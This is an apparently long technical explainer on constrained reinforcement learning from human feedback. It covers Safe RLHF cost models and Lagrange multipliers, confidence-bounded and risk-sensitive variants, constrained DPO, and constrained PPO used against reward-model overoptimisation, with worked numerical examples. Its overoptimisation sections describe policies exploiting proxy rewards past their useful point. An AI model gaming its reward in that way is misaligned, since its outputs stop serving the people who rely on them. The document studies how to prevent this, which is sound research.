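where C is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are the two answers' safety labels, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term ranks the answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

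A limit on harm needs those extra terms because comparisons alone don't determine the zero point for costs, just as they don't for rewards. Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.13 and each label term is 0.31, so the loss is 0.75. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.13, but the safe answer now has a cost of 2, so its label term rises to 2.13 and the loss rises to 2.27.

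The label terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model. Labelling an answer unsafe amounts to ranking it as more harmful than an imaginary answer with a cost of 0, which lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

On test data from each of the three training rounds, the cost models matched 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of the safety labels, and between 74% and 76% of the rankings. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. This is probably because a classifier is not trained to distinguish a slightly harmful answer from a very harmful one, so the policy gets little reward for partial progress.

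### A constrained decision problem and its Lagrangian

A constrained decision problem (formally, a constrained Markov decision process) has states, actions and rewards like any reinforcement-learning problem, plus one or more costs, each with a limit. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays within every limit. The aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Researchers have also used such limits to counter overoptimisation.

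Safe RLHF has one cost and treats the whole answer as the thing to be scored:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer the policy might write to have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They set the limit, b, to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the next two, which left a margin below zero.

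The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price:

L(θ, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · (E[C(x, y)] − b), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. Training adjusts the policy to maximise L and λ to minimise it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and the lowest value of L is the expected reward. The constrained problem is therefore equivalent to maximising L under the worst-case λ. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* for a bounded set of multipliers, provided that the set contains an optimal multiplier and that some policy meets every limit with a margin.

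*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a small example with two completions, A and B. A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. If the policy generates A with probability p, its average cost is 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3, so a limit of 0 allows A at most 30% of the time. The reference model already generates A 30% of the time, and the KL coefficient β is 0.05.

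For a fixed λ, the best policy follows the usual closed-form formula, with r − λC in place of r. At λ = 0, it almost always writes A. At λ = 1, r − λC is 0.3 for both completions, so the best policy is the reference model, which meets the harm limit exactly. The correct λ is therefore 1, and small errors in it change the policy a great deal. The best policy writes A 76% of the time at λ = 0.9 and 5% at λ = 1.1.

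### Updating the policy and the multiplier

In a real problem nobody knows the correct price in advance, so Safe RLHF adjusts it during training. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. Generalised advantage estimation gives every token one advantage for reward, A_R, and another for cost, A_C.
3. PPO updates the policy, holding λ fixed.
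4. The multiplier rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

Leaving clipping aside, the third step is ordinary PPO with the combined advantage

A = (A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ)

A token with A_R = 2 and A_C = 1 makes the answer both more helpful and more harmful than expected. At λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, so training makes the token more likely. At λ = 2, it is 0, and training leaves the token's probability unchanged. At λ = 4, it is −2 / 5 = −0.4, and training makes the token less likely.

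Dividing A_R − λA_C by 1 + λ gives a weighted average of A_R and −A_C, so a large λ changes the balance between the two without making the updates larger. Safe RLHF also splits the KL penalty, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the cost. After the two are combined, the penalty's coefficient is β / 2 whatever λ is.

The multiplier's update is

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − b)

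where α is a step size and the average cost is a running average of the cost model's scores. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3, as in the later rounds, and the average cost is −1. The excess is 2, so log λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. The average answer is already on the safe side of zero, but the pressure continues until the average reaches −3. At λ = 4 the same excess would raise λ by 38%, to 5.5, because the step is proportional to λ.

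### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. In each round, the latest policy generated three to six answers to every prompt, labellers judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning. From the second round, the researchers also wrote prompts intended to draw harmful answers from the current policy. Each round's KL penalty used the previous round's policy as the reference model, so the penalty did not keep the final model close to Alpaca-7B.

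On the evaluation prompts, labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The researchers also compared models in pairs and fitted Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The table shows the final model's Elo gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rates they imply.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
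|---|---|---|
| People | 364 points (89%) | 238 points (80%) |
| GPT-4 | 245 points (80%) | 268 points (82%) |

The intermediate models often failed. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model began with a refusal but went on to discuss the merits of knives and guns. The third-round model refused and suggested sources of help.

These improvements are large, but they can't be credited to the constraint alone, because each round also added human labels and new prompts aimed at the policy's weaknesses. The evaluation prompts were largely chosen for their risks, so refusing was often the right answer, and the results are weak evidence of whether the model also refused innocent requests.

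In a more informative comparison on the first round's data, training with PPO on the single overall preference made the policy notably more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Both the labels and the training method differed, so either could explain the gap.

### Fixed weights

A simpler way to use two scores is to choose a weight ν in advance and train on r − νC. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but according to GPT-4 their improvements were still smaller than Safe RLHF's.

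This is surprising, because in theory one fixed weight should do just as well. Once the multiplier has settled, the policy maximises r − λC with a constant λ, as in the two-completion example at λ = 1. Perhaps the best fixed weight lay between the ones tested. The formula for fixed weights also doesn't divide by 1 + ν, so a high weight makes the scores larger relative to the KL penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference model. The experiment therefore shows that a moving multiplier is a convenient way to find a good balance, but it doesn't show that the weight must keep changing.

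Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the weight before any policy training. They substitute the best policy for each λ into the Lagrangian, including the KL penalty, which leaves a function of λ alone:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_ref[ exp((r − λC) / β) ] ] + λb

The inner average is over answers from the reference model, so we can estimate it by sampling. The function g(λ) is convex, and its slope is b minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. If that cost exceeds b, the slope is negative and the minimum lies at a larger λ, so a binary search can find it. In the two-completion example, g(1) is 0.3, which equals the reward of the best policy within the limit.

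The researchers used this weight to choose among several answers from a model without changing its parameters. For a 3B Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Lower weights exceeded the harm limit, and higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, still had the best overall trade-off in their tests.

They also found that a judge model may not clearly distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separately trained reward and cost models. GPT-4's judgements in the comparison with fixed weights may have the same weakness.

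### A limit on the average

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give a few very harmful answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0. The constraint lets a policy offset a dangerous answer to one user with extremely cautious answers to others.

A developer also has to estimate the average from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this second problem with a method called HC-RLHF. They divide the prompts into two sets. On the first, they train a policy under a deliberately pessimistic limit, adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. On the second, they test the finished policy by calculating

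upper bound = average cost + t · s / √m

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen risk of error. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the developer accepts a 5% risk. With 1,000 answers, the upper bound is −0.5 + 0.52 = 0.02, so the policy fails. If the average and standard deviation stay the same over 2,000 answers, the bound falls to −0.13 and the policy passes.

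Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most the chosen risk. The t-distribution version assumes that the sample average is roughly normal, which is reasonable for large samples. They tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability and improved on earlier methods in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

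The guarantee still covers only the average, and only for prompts like those in the test. It also depends on what a cost of zero means, which the data do not determine because their cost model uses only the ranking term and leaves out the safety labels. The proof holds for any limit the developer picks, but somebody has to work out separately which limit corresponds to acceptable harm.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses rare, severe harm. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the new policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. The new policy satisfies first-order stochastic dominance if, for every cost level, it is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed that level.

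Suppose five answers from the reference policy have costs of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 6, while five from a new policy have costs of −8, −8, −8, −2 and 10. The average cost falls from 0.4 to −3.2, so the new policy meets an average limit of 0. But it fails the dominance test because its worst answer has a higher cost than the reference policy's worst.

Developers can give more weight to the highest costs. The paper proves that these weighted constraints control a broad class of spectral risk measures, which are averages that count some parts of a distribution more than others. In its experiments, RAD gave more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, including on kinds of prompt outside the training data, and was about as helpful. But the protection is relative to the reference policy, so if that policy often gives harmful answers, a new policy can satisfy dominance and still give many of them.

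### What the cost model counts as harm

All of these limits apply to the cost model's scores, so a mistaken score can make a harmful policy look acceptable or a harmless one look dangerous. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the original cost model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning. One of their prompts asks how a character in a novel might realistically pick a lock. The cost model classed the answer as unsafe, even though it says this is impossible without a lockpick and recommends calling a locksmith.

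Pandit and colleagues also object to the ranking term, which pushes one answer's cost above the other's even when both are safe. They argue that because five answers to a prompt give ten pairs but only five safety labels, the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero.

Dai and colleagues' published loss doesn't have this imbalance, because it includes the labels of both answers in every pair. Suppose a safe answer has a cost of 0 and a still safer one has a cost of −1. The ranking term pushes the first answer's cost up with a gradient of 0.27, but its label pushes the cost down more strongly, with a gradient of 0.5. The cost model can still assign wrong costs to answers outside its training data, but the number of pairs doesn't cause those errors.

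Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model as a plain classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, their model passed 786, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. The original cost model passed only 94, so it must have rejected more than 600 safe answers. Its accuracy here was therefore far below the roughly 85% it reached on the original test data. The new prompts included many attempts to get around safeguards, which may explain part of the difference.

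### A fixed penalty

The same paper replaces the moving multiplier with a penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise E[r] − λ · max(E[C] − b, 0)

This penalty falls to zero once average harm reaches the limit, whereas a fixed weight on harm makes training keep reducing harm even after the policy is safe enough. With the penalty, any fixed λ above 1 gives the correct policy in the two-completion example, so the developer no longer has to find the exact value.

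The paper's theorem concerns the policy that maximises this objective exactly. That policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, since otherwise the latter would score higher. For the same reason, λ times its excess cost cannot exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the extra reward is at most R_max, so the excess cost is at most R_max / λ. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the extra reward can then be as large as 2R_max, so the bound should be 2R_max / λ.

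PPO is not guaranteed to find the exact maximum, and the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max. The limit also still applies only on average, as they acknowledge, so "certifiable" means less than it might seem to.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their policy had a win rate of 54% against Safe RLHF's on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 prompts designed to bypass safeguards, their cost model judged 106 of their policy's answers safe, against 22 of Safe RLHF's. The policy had been trained against that cost model, so the human comparisons are better evidence. Since both the cost model and the penalty were new, a developer cannot tell from these results which change helped.

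### Steadier multipliers

Updating the multiplier λ during training can be unstable because λ and the policy each adjust to the other with a delay. When the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises. By the time the policy has become safe, λ may be far too high, which makes the policy overcautious. Then λ falls too far and the cycle repeats.

Li and colleagues show this in a simple game where one player chooses x to raise the product xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time, x becomes x + αy and y becomes y − αx. The squared distance from the solution then grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step, so the players spiral away from the solution. Averages over the whole run can still approach it, but a developer deploys the last policy, not an average.

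Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates how the other side will change. In practice, they replace the multiplier's latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. If the excess cost falls from 2 to 1, the ordinary update keeps raising λ, but the optimistic one uses 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and leaves λ unchanged because the policy is already improving.

The researchers prove that the last policy approaches the exact solution at a geometric rate if the policy can be any probability distribution over answers and every average is calculated exactly. For a policy with adjustable parameters and noisy estimates, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best policy. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update.

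On the two-completion problem, the optimistic method converged while the ordinary one kept oscillating. The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models, and the optimistic method reached higher reward and lower cost. They had chosen large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The step for λ was 0.5, at least twelve times what Dai and colleagues had used, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The experiment shows that optimistic updates tolerate large step sizes better, but not that they improve a well-tuned run. It also used PPO and applied the prediction only to λ, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested.

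Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for a different setting, in which an interaction can continue indefinitely and later rewards count for less. Their algorithms have no reward or cost model. At every step, people compare samples of behaviour and also judge whether single samples are harmless, and the algorithm converts the proportions into estimates of advantage and safety. For the faster of the two algorithms, the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are both at most of the order of

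1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ)

T is the number of updates, M the number of people asked about each sample, H the length of the samples and γ the discount factor. The constant L depends on how people's choices reflect the underlying scores. More updates, more people and longer samples each reduce one source of error.

These bounds apply to averages over all T policies, so some individual policies may far exceed the limit. The researchers tested the algorithms only on a simulated problem with 10 states, 4 actions and artificial feedback. Raising M from 16 to 64 helped the faster algorithm, but raising it to 256 brought almost no further benefit. That algorithm needs comparisons for every combination of state and action, which is manageable with 40 combinations but impossible when every partial text is a state.

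### Constrained DPO

In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) also impose the limit, but without reinforcement learning. They relabel a fixed set of answer pairs by scoring each answer as r − λC, for a given λ, and drawing new preferences from the Bradley–Terry model with those scores. They then run DPO on the relabelled pairs, measure the average cost of the new policy's answers, and adjust λ. Unlike ordinary DPO, the method needs trained reward and cost models.

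They prove that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian have the same optimum, and that DPO finds the right policy for each λ if there is enough relabelled data and the model fits it perfectly. These conditions are as demanding as they are for ordinary DPO.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 2,000 test prompts, with five answers to each. The table gives average scores from a reward model and a cost model, and the spread of the costs.

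| Model | Reward | Cost | Spread of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Ordinary DPO earned the highest reward but had the highest cost, so training for helpfulness alone made the answers more harmful. Both constrained DPO policies met the cost limit of 0 and earned more reward than the Safe RLHF policy. That comparison is uneven because the Safe RLHF policy started from Alpaca-7B, which is based on the older LLaMA, and had been through only one of its three rounds.

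Liu, Zheng and Sun consider the policy with λ = 0.4 the best because it has the highest reward of those within the limit. The cost model classifies an answer as harmful if its cost is above zero. If each policy's costs are roughly normally distributed and the last column gives their standard deviation, about 49% of the λ = 0.4 policy's answers have a cost above zero, compared with about 13% of the Safe RLHF policy's.

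## Stopping each reward at its useful limit: constrained PPO on dialogue

Safe RLHF uses a Lagrangian method to limit harm. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) applies the same method to the rewards themselves to prevent overoptimisation. Developers often add several rewards together, and each may stop tracking quality at a different point, so there may be no good time to stop training on the sum. The paper sets a separate threshold for each reward and adjusts the rewards' weights during training to hold each reward at its threshold.

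### Two rewards for a line of dialogue

The policy was GPT-2, which had to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a dataset of transcripts of people talking. It earned two rewards, both based on the line that actually came next:

- METEOR measures how closely the wording matches that line, counting synonyms as well as identical words.
- The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as giving information or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

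Ordinary PPO trains on a sum with fixed weights:

reward = α_met · METEOR + α_int · intent − KL penalty

Both rewards came from automatic measures rather than human preferences, and the evaluation score averaged six other automatic measures. Three of these count word sequences shared with the actual next line, and three measure the variety and length of the replies. The researchers wanted a score that would fall if the policy pushed either reward too far, and they did not try to imitate human judgement.

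The experiment can therefore test whether constraints prevent overoptimisation, but not whether the replies are good. For example, in one conversation, a doctor offers to examine a patient with a sore throat. A reply in which the patient complains of feeling really bad scored 0.66, while the reply "What's wrong with your food?" scored 0.67.

### Proxy points

A reward's proxy point is the value beyond which raising the reward lowers the evaluation score. To look for these points, the researchers trained with PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. They did five runs for each reward and measured the evaluation score 20 times per run. With both rewards, the score rose and then fell.

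The two peaks would be the right thresholds if the rewards were independent. But training on one reward may also change the other, and this moves the peak. Suppose two rewards, u and v, start at 0 and the evaluation score is

2 − (u − 1)² − (v − 1)²

The best policy has u = v = 1. If training on u leaves v at 0, the score peaks at the correct value, u = 1. If v rises by half as much as u, the score peaks at u = 1.2, because the gain from raising v outweighs the small loss from raising u past 1. Training on v alone would likewise put the peak at v = 1.2, so both thresholds would be too high.

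Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards, ignoring regions with few measurements. Its highest point was at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the peaks for each reward separately. No run had reached this point. Its exact location is uncertain because the surface was a degree-10 polynomial with 66 coefficients, fitted to only about 200 measurements. However, the highest point stayed in the same region when they used only five measurements per run.

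### Objectives with thresholds

The researchers compared several ways of using the thresholds.

| Method | What it maximises | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | KL divergence at most its target |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | METEOR ≤ 0.23, intent ≤ 0.48, KL divergence at most its target |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | METEOR ≥ 0.23, intent ≥ 0.48 |
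| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | METEOR = 0.23, intent = 0.48 |

A fifth method, PPO-SAT, penalises the squared distance of each reward from its threshold. It still needs fixed weights to balance the two penalties.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO maximise closeness, meaning the negative of the KL divergence, because there is no reason to raise a reward beyond its proxy point. Many policies could meet the thresholds, and the objective has to choose among them. Gao and colleagues had compared KL divergence to a resource that a policy spends to earn reward, and these two methods spend as little of it as possible. Without the thresholds, the best policy would simply be the reference model.

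For μ-PPO the Lagrangian is

L = −KL + μ_met · (METEOR − 0.23) + μ_int · (intent − 0.48)

where each reward stands for its average and neither multiplier can be negative. A multiplier rises while its reward is too low and falls towards zero once the reward passes its threshold. The reward may still drift higher as a side effect of training on the other one. ξ-PPO prevents this by allowing negative multipliers, which push a reward back down.

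### Bounded multipliers

Noisy estimates can make the multipliers unstable, so the researchers bounded them. μ-PPO passes each multiplier through the sigmoid function σ to get a weight w between 0 and 1. ξ-PPO uses the hyperbolic tangent, which gives weights between −1 and 1. Each reward has its own value function and advantage, and PPO trains on the combination

A = (2 − w_met − w_int) · A_KL + w_met · A_met + w_int · A_int

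where A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference model. The three weights always add up to 2. If both rewards are far below their thresholds, w_met and w_int approach 1, and closeness counts for almost nothing. If METEOR has reached its threshold and its weight has fallen to 0.2, while intent is still low with a weight of 0.9, closeness has a weight of 0.9. In ξ-PPO, weights of −0.5 for METEOR and 0.2 for intent would give closeness a weight of 2.3.

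Two further adjustments to the multiplier updates helped. The optimiser used little momentum, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high long after a reward had reached its threshold. The updates also used the rewards that replies earned instead of the value networks' predictions, which were inaccurate early in training.

### Which variants worked

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, averaged over five runs of 128,000 steps, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. Its rewards settled near both thresholds. In μ-PPO, the intent reward continued to rise past its proxy point, which may explain the difference.

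All-PPO kept both rewards below their thresholds but did worse. It maximises the same rewards that its constraints limit, and the researchers attribute the large swings in its multipliers to this conflict.

For a fair comparison with ordinary PPO, they tried ten pairs of fixed weights and kept the best, which matched the ten runs they had used to find the proxy points. They suggest that adjusting the weights alongside the policy helps in itself, since in constrained problems even the correct weights may not lead to the right policy if they stay fixed. But as with Safe RLHF, fixed weights could reach the same policy in principle, because ordinary PPO with β = 1 and the same two multipliers as its weights has the same optimum. The constrained methods probably did better because they found better weights. The ten PPO runs also seem to have shared one KL target, so a different target might have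 narrowed the gap.

Moving both thresholds by 10% in either direction lowered ξ-PPO's final score. With lower thresholds, the policy met them sooner and could start moving back towards the reference model, so the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, training gave no weight to staying close to the reference model and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the fitted surface also worked better than those from the two separate peaks.

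Another weakness of fixed weights is that the best values depend on how long training lasts. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO held its evaluation score better than PPO, but one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the usual length. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score fell too.

### Finding the thresholds in one run

Ten preliminary runs would be expensive with a large model, so the researchers also searched for the thresholds during a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two rewards, it works as follows:

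1. Start with three pairs of thresholds close to the untrained policy's scores.
2. Train with ξ-PPO until the policy reaches each pair, and measure the evaluation score there.
3. Replace the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two, and train towards the new pair.
4. Depending on the result, try a point further out or closer in, or shrink the whole triangle, then repeat.

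Suppose the three pairs of intent and METEOR thresholds are (0.42, 0.16), (0.44, 0.20) and (0.46, 0.18), and the first is the worst. The midpoint of the others is (0.45, 0.19), so the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.22).

Some threshold pairs are impossible to reach, so the researchers allowed each at most an eighth of the run. The search achieved a strong evaluation score in 256,000 steps, whereas PPO needed about 1.4 million, including the runs for tuning its weights. The search sometimes stopped at a local peak. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the three starting pairs may already have been fairly good.

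They repeated the test with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, as a third reward. The search again beat PPO, using a third of the training steps. However, BLEU is one of the six measures in the evaluation score, and the paper does not describe a separate score for this test.

All of these methods need access to the true measure of quality, which is a serious limitation. Automatic scores cost almost nothing, but if humans judged quality, every measurement would require new labels. A developer who can afford those labels could also use them to retrain the reward model. The experiments were also small enough to run on a single GPU, where most runs took 8 to 10 hours. Short lines of dialogue also leave a policy less room to exploit a reward than long answers do.

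### The adaptive KL coefficient

Ordinary PPO often contains a multiplier of this kind already. To hold a run at its target divergence, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, the relative error is 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the relative error is 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates.

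When reward is maximised subject to a limit on KL divergence, the Lagrange multiplier for that limit should rise in proportion to KL − target, which is the numerator of e. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that β therefore behaves like a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary PPO with an adaptive β maximises reward within a limit on divergence, while μ-PPO minimises divergence subject to a required reward. With a single reward, both lead to policies of the form π_ref · exp(r / β) / Z, and the developer chooses either the distance or the reward at which to stop. With several rewards, a KL target limits only the total movement, so one reward can pass its proxy point while another is still too low.

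An adaptive β can also respond too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO's adaptive KL coefficient started at 0.05, and its reward began to fall midway through training. By then the policy had moved so far from the initial model that the KL term dominated the reward.

Developers now use similar rules for other quantities. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) describes one for the length of a video-reasoning model's answers:

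λ_new = clip(λ + 0.01 · (average length − target) / target, 0, 5)

Here λ is the weight on a reward for short answers. If the target length is 2,500 tokens and the average answer is 3,000, λ rises by 0.002 per step. The rule uses answer length rather than the length reward because that reward is 1 for every answer below the target, so it could not show when λ should fall.

Multipliers need more care with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a developer trains on r₀ + λr₁, where the two rewards are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + λ²), so at λ = 1 both rewards have an effective weight of 0.71. Raising λ to 3 increases the weight on r₁ only to 0.95 and cuts the weight on r₀ to 0.32. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses how changing one multiplier in this way also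 changes the influence of the other rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version that computes each reward's advantage separately and then applies the multipliers, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with PPO.

### A later test with a learned reward

In their 2025 tests of behaviour-supported regularisation, Dai and colleagues used ξ-PPO as the constrained baseline, with a learned reward model and an 8B gold model. To set the threshold, they trained PPO without a KL penalty several times, noted the proxy score at which the gold score peaked in each run, and chose the most cautious of these scores. They also replaced the hyperbolic tangent with clipping between −1 and 1, because their large batches meant fewer updates and the multiplier adjusted too slowly with the tangent.

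The gold score kept changing even while the proxy score stayed near its threshold, and answer length varied unpredictably, more than with any other method tested. Policies with the same average proxy score can write answers of very different quality, so a threshold on that score may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. Exact optimisation would settle on the policy among these with the lowest KL divergence, and the gold score would stop changing, so unstable training was probably part of the problem. The test used only one reward, so it does not show how well the method balances several learned rewards.

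## Training for creative writing

Moskovitz and colleagues could set their thresholds because they had a formula for the quality of a dialogue, but nobody has such a formula for poems. A program can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but only readers can judge whether it is good, and they often disagree. Asking them to score poems out of ten does not resolve these disagreements, because readers use the scale differently.

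In 2025 and 2026, several teams nevertheless used policy gradients to train models to write. All used some form of GRPO and differed mainly in where the reward came from.

### How WritingBench and LitBench score writing

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 writing requests. Only 242 are about literature and art, and the others include business reports, legal documents and advertisements. For each request, a language model writes five criteria. A critic model, a 7B Qwen model fine-tuned on 50,000 examples, then marks the response out of 10 on each criterion, and the final score is the average. This method agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two methods that used the same criteria for every request.

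WritingBench scores are comparable only within a paper, because the same model can score differently in different papers. Wu and colleagues report 8.15 out of 10 for OpenAI's o1-Preview and 7.01 for Llama 3.3 70B. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.57 and 50.43 out of 100 for the same two models. On a 10-point scale, o1-Preview's score is 1.3 points lower in *UniCreative* and Llama's is 2.0 points lower, so subtracting a constant would not convert one paper's scores into the other's.

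*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests judges of creative writing rather than writers. It uses pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a story and readers vote. A judge's score is the share of 2,480 pairs in which it picks the story with more upvotes. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the newer story had more upvotes. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

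The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%.

Upvotes may reward jokes and familiar authors, and they are not expert opinions. To test the reward model on readers, Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and selected the stories the model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Crowd-workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time, which is weak agreement for stories at opposite ends of the model's ranking.

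In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, trained annotators with experience of judging creative work scored model-written pieces from 51 genres. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs that had no obvious errors or large differences in length and on which at least two of three annotators agreed. Four ordinary reward models picked the piece the annotators preferred 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 judge models averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. One reward model that reasons before choosing scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others of the same kind scored between 50% and 63%.

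The average for ordinary reward models is a little unreliable because one of the four was built for mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's in every genre, which looks like a copying error. Still, these models do far better on general benchmarks, so much of their usual accuracy probably comes from detecting mistakes. *HoWToBench* (2026) instead gives the evaluator a piece by an expert human writer as a standard for each task.

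### A penalty for ignoring the request

Many writing requests include requirements that are easier to check than quality, such as a word limit. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project, therefore evaluates every completion twice. A reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs scores its quality. A 72B Qwen model then turns the request into a checklist, and the completion passes only if it meets every item.

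The method subtracts a penalty δ from the reward of every completion that fails. It recalculates δ for each group, so that even the best-written failure ends up at least γ below the group's new average:

δ = (n · r_max + n · γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of completions, k the number that fail, r_max the highest reward among the failures, and S the sum of all the original rewards. The penalty lowers the average to (S − kδ) / n. Setting r_max − δ equal to that average minus γ and solving for δ gives the formula.

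Suppose a user wants a slogan of at most 15 words. The policy writes four slogans, with rewards of 9, 7, 5 and 4, and the first is too long. With γ = 1, the penalty is (36 + 4 − 25) / 3 = 5.

| Reward | Within the limit | Reward after penalty | GRPO advantage without penalty | GRPO advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 4 | 1.43 | −0.82 |
| 7 | Yes | 7 | 0.39 | 1.63 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | −0.65 | 0 |
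| 4 | Yes | 4 | −1.17 | −0.82 |

Training would have favoured the long slogan but now discourages it. It still discourages the last slogan, which is within the limit but dull.

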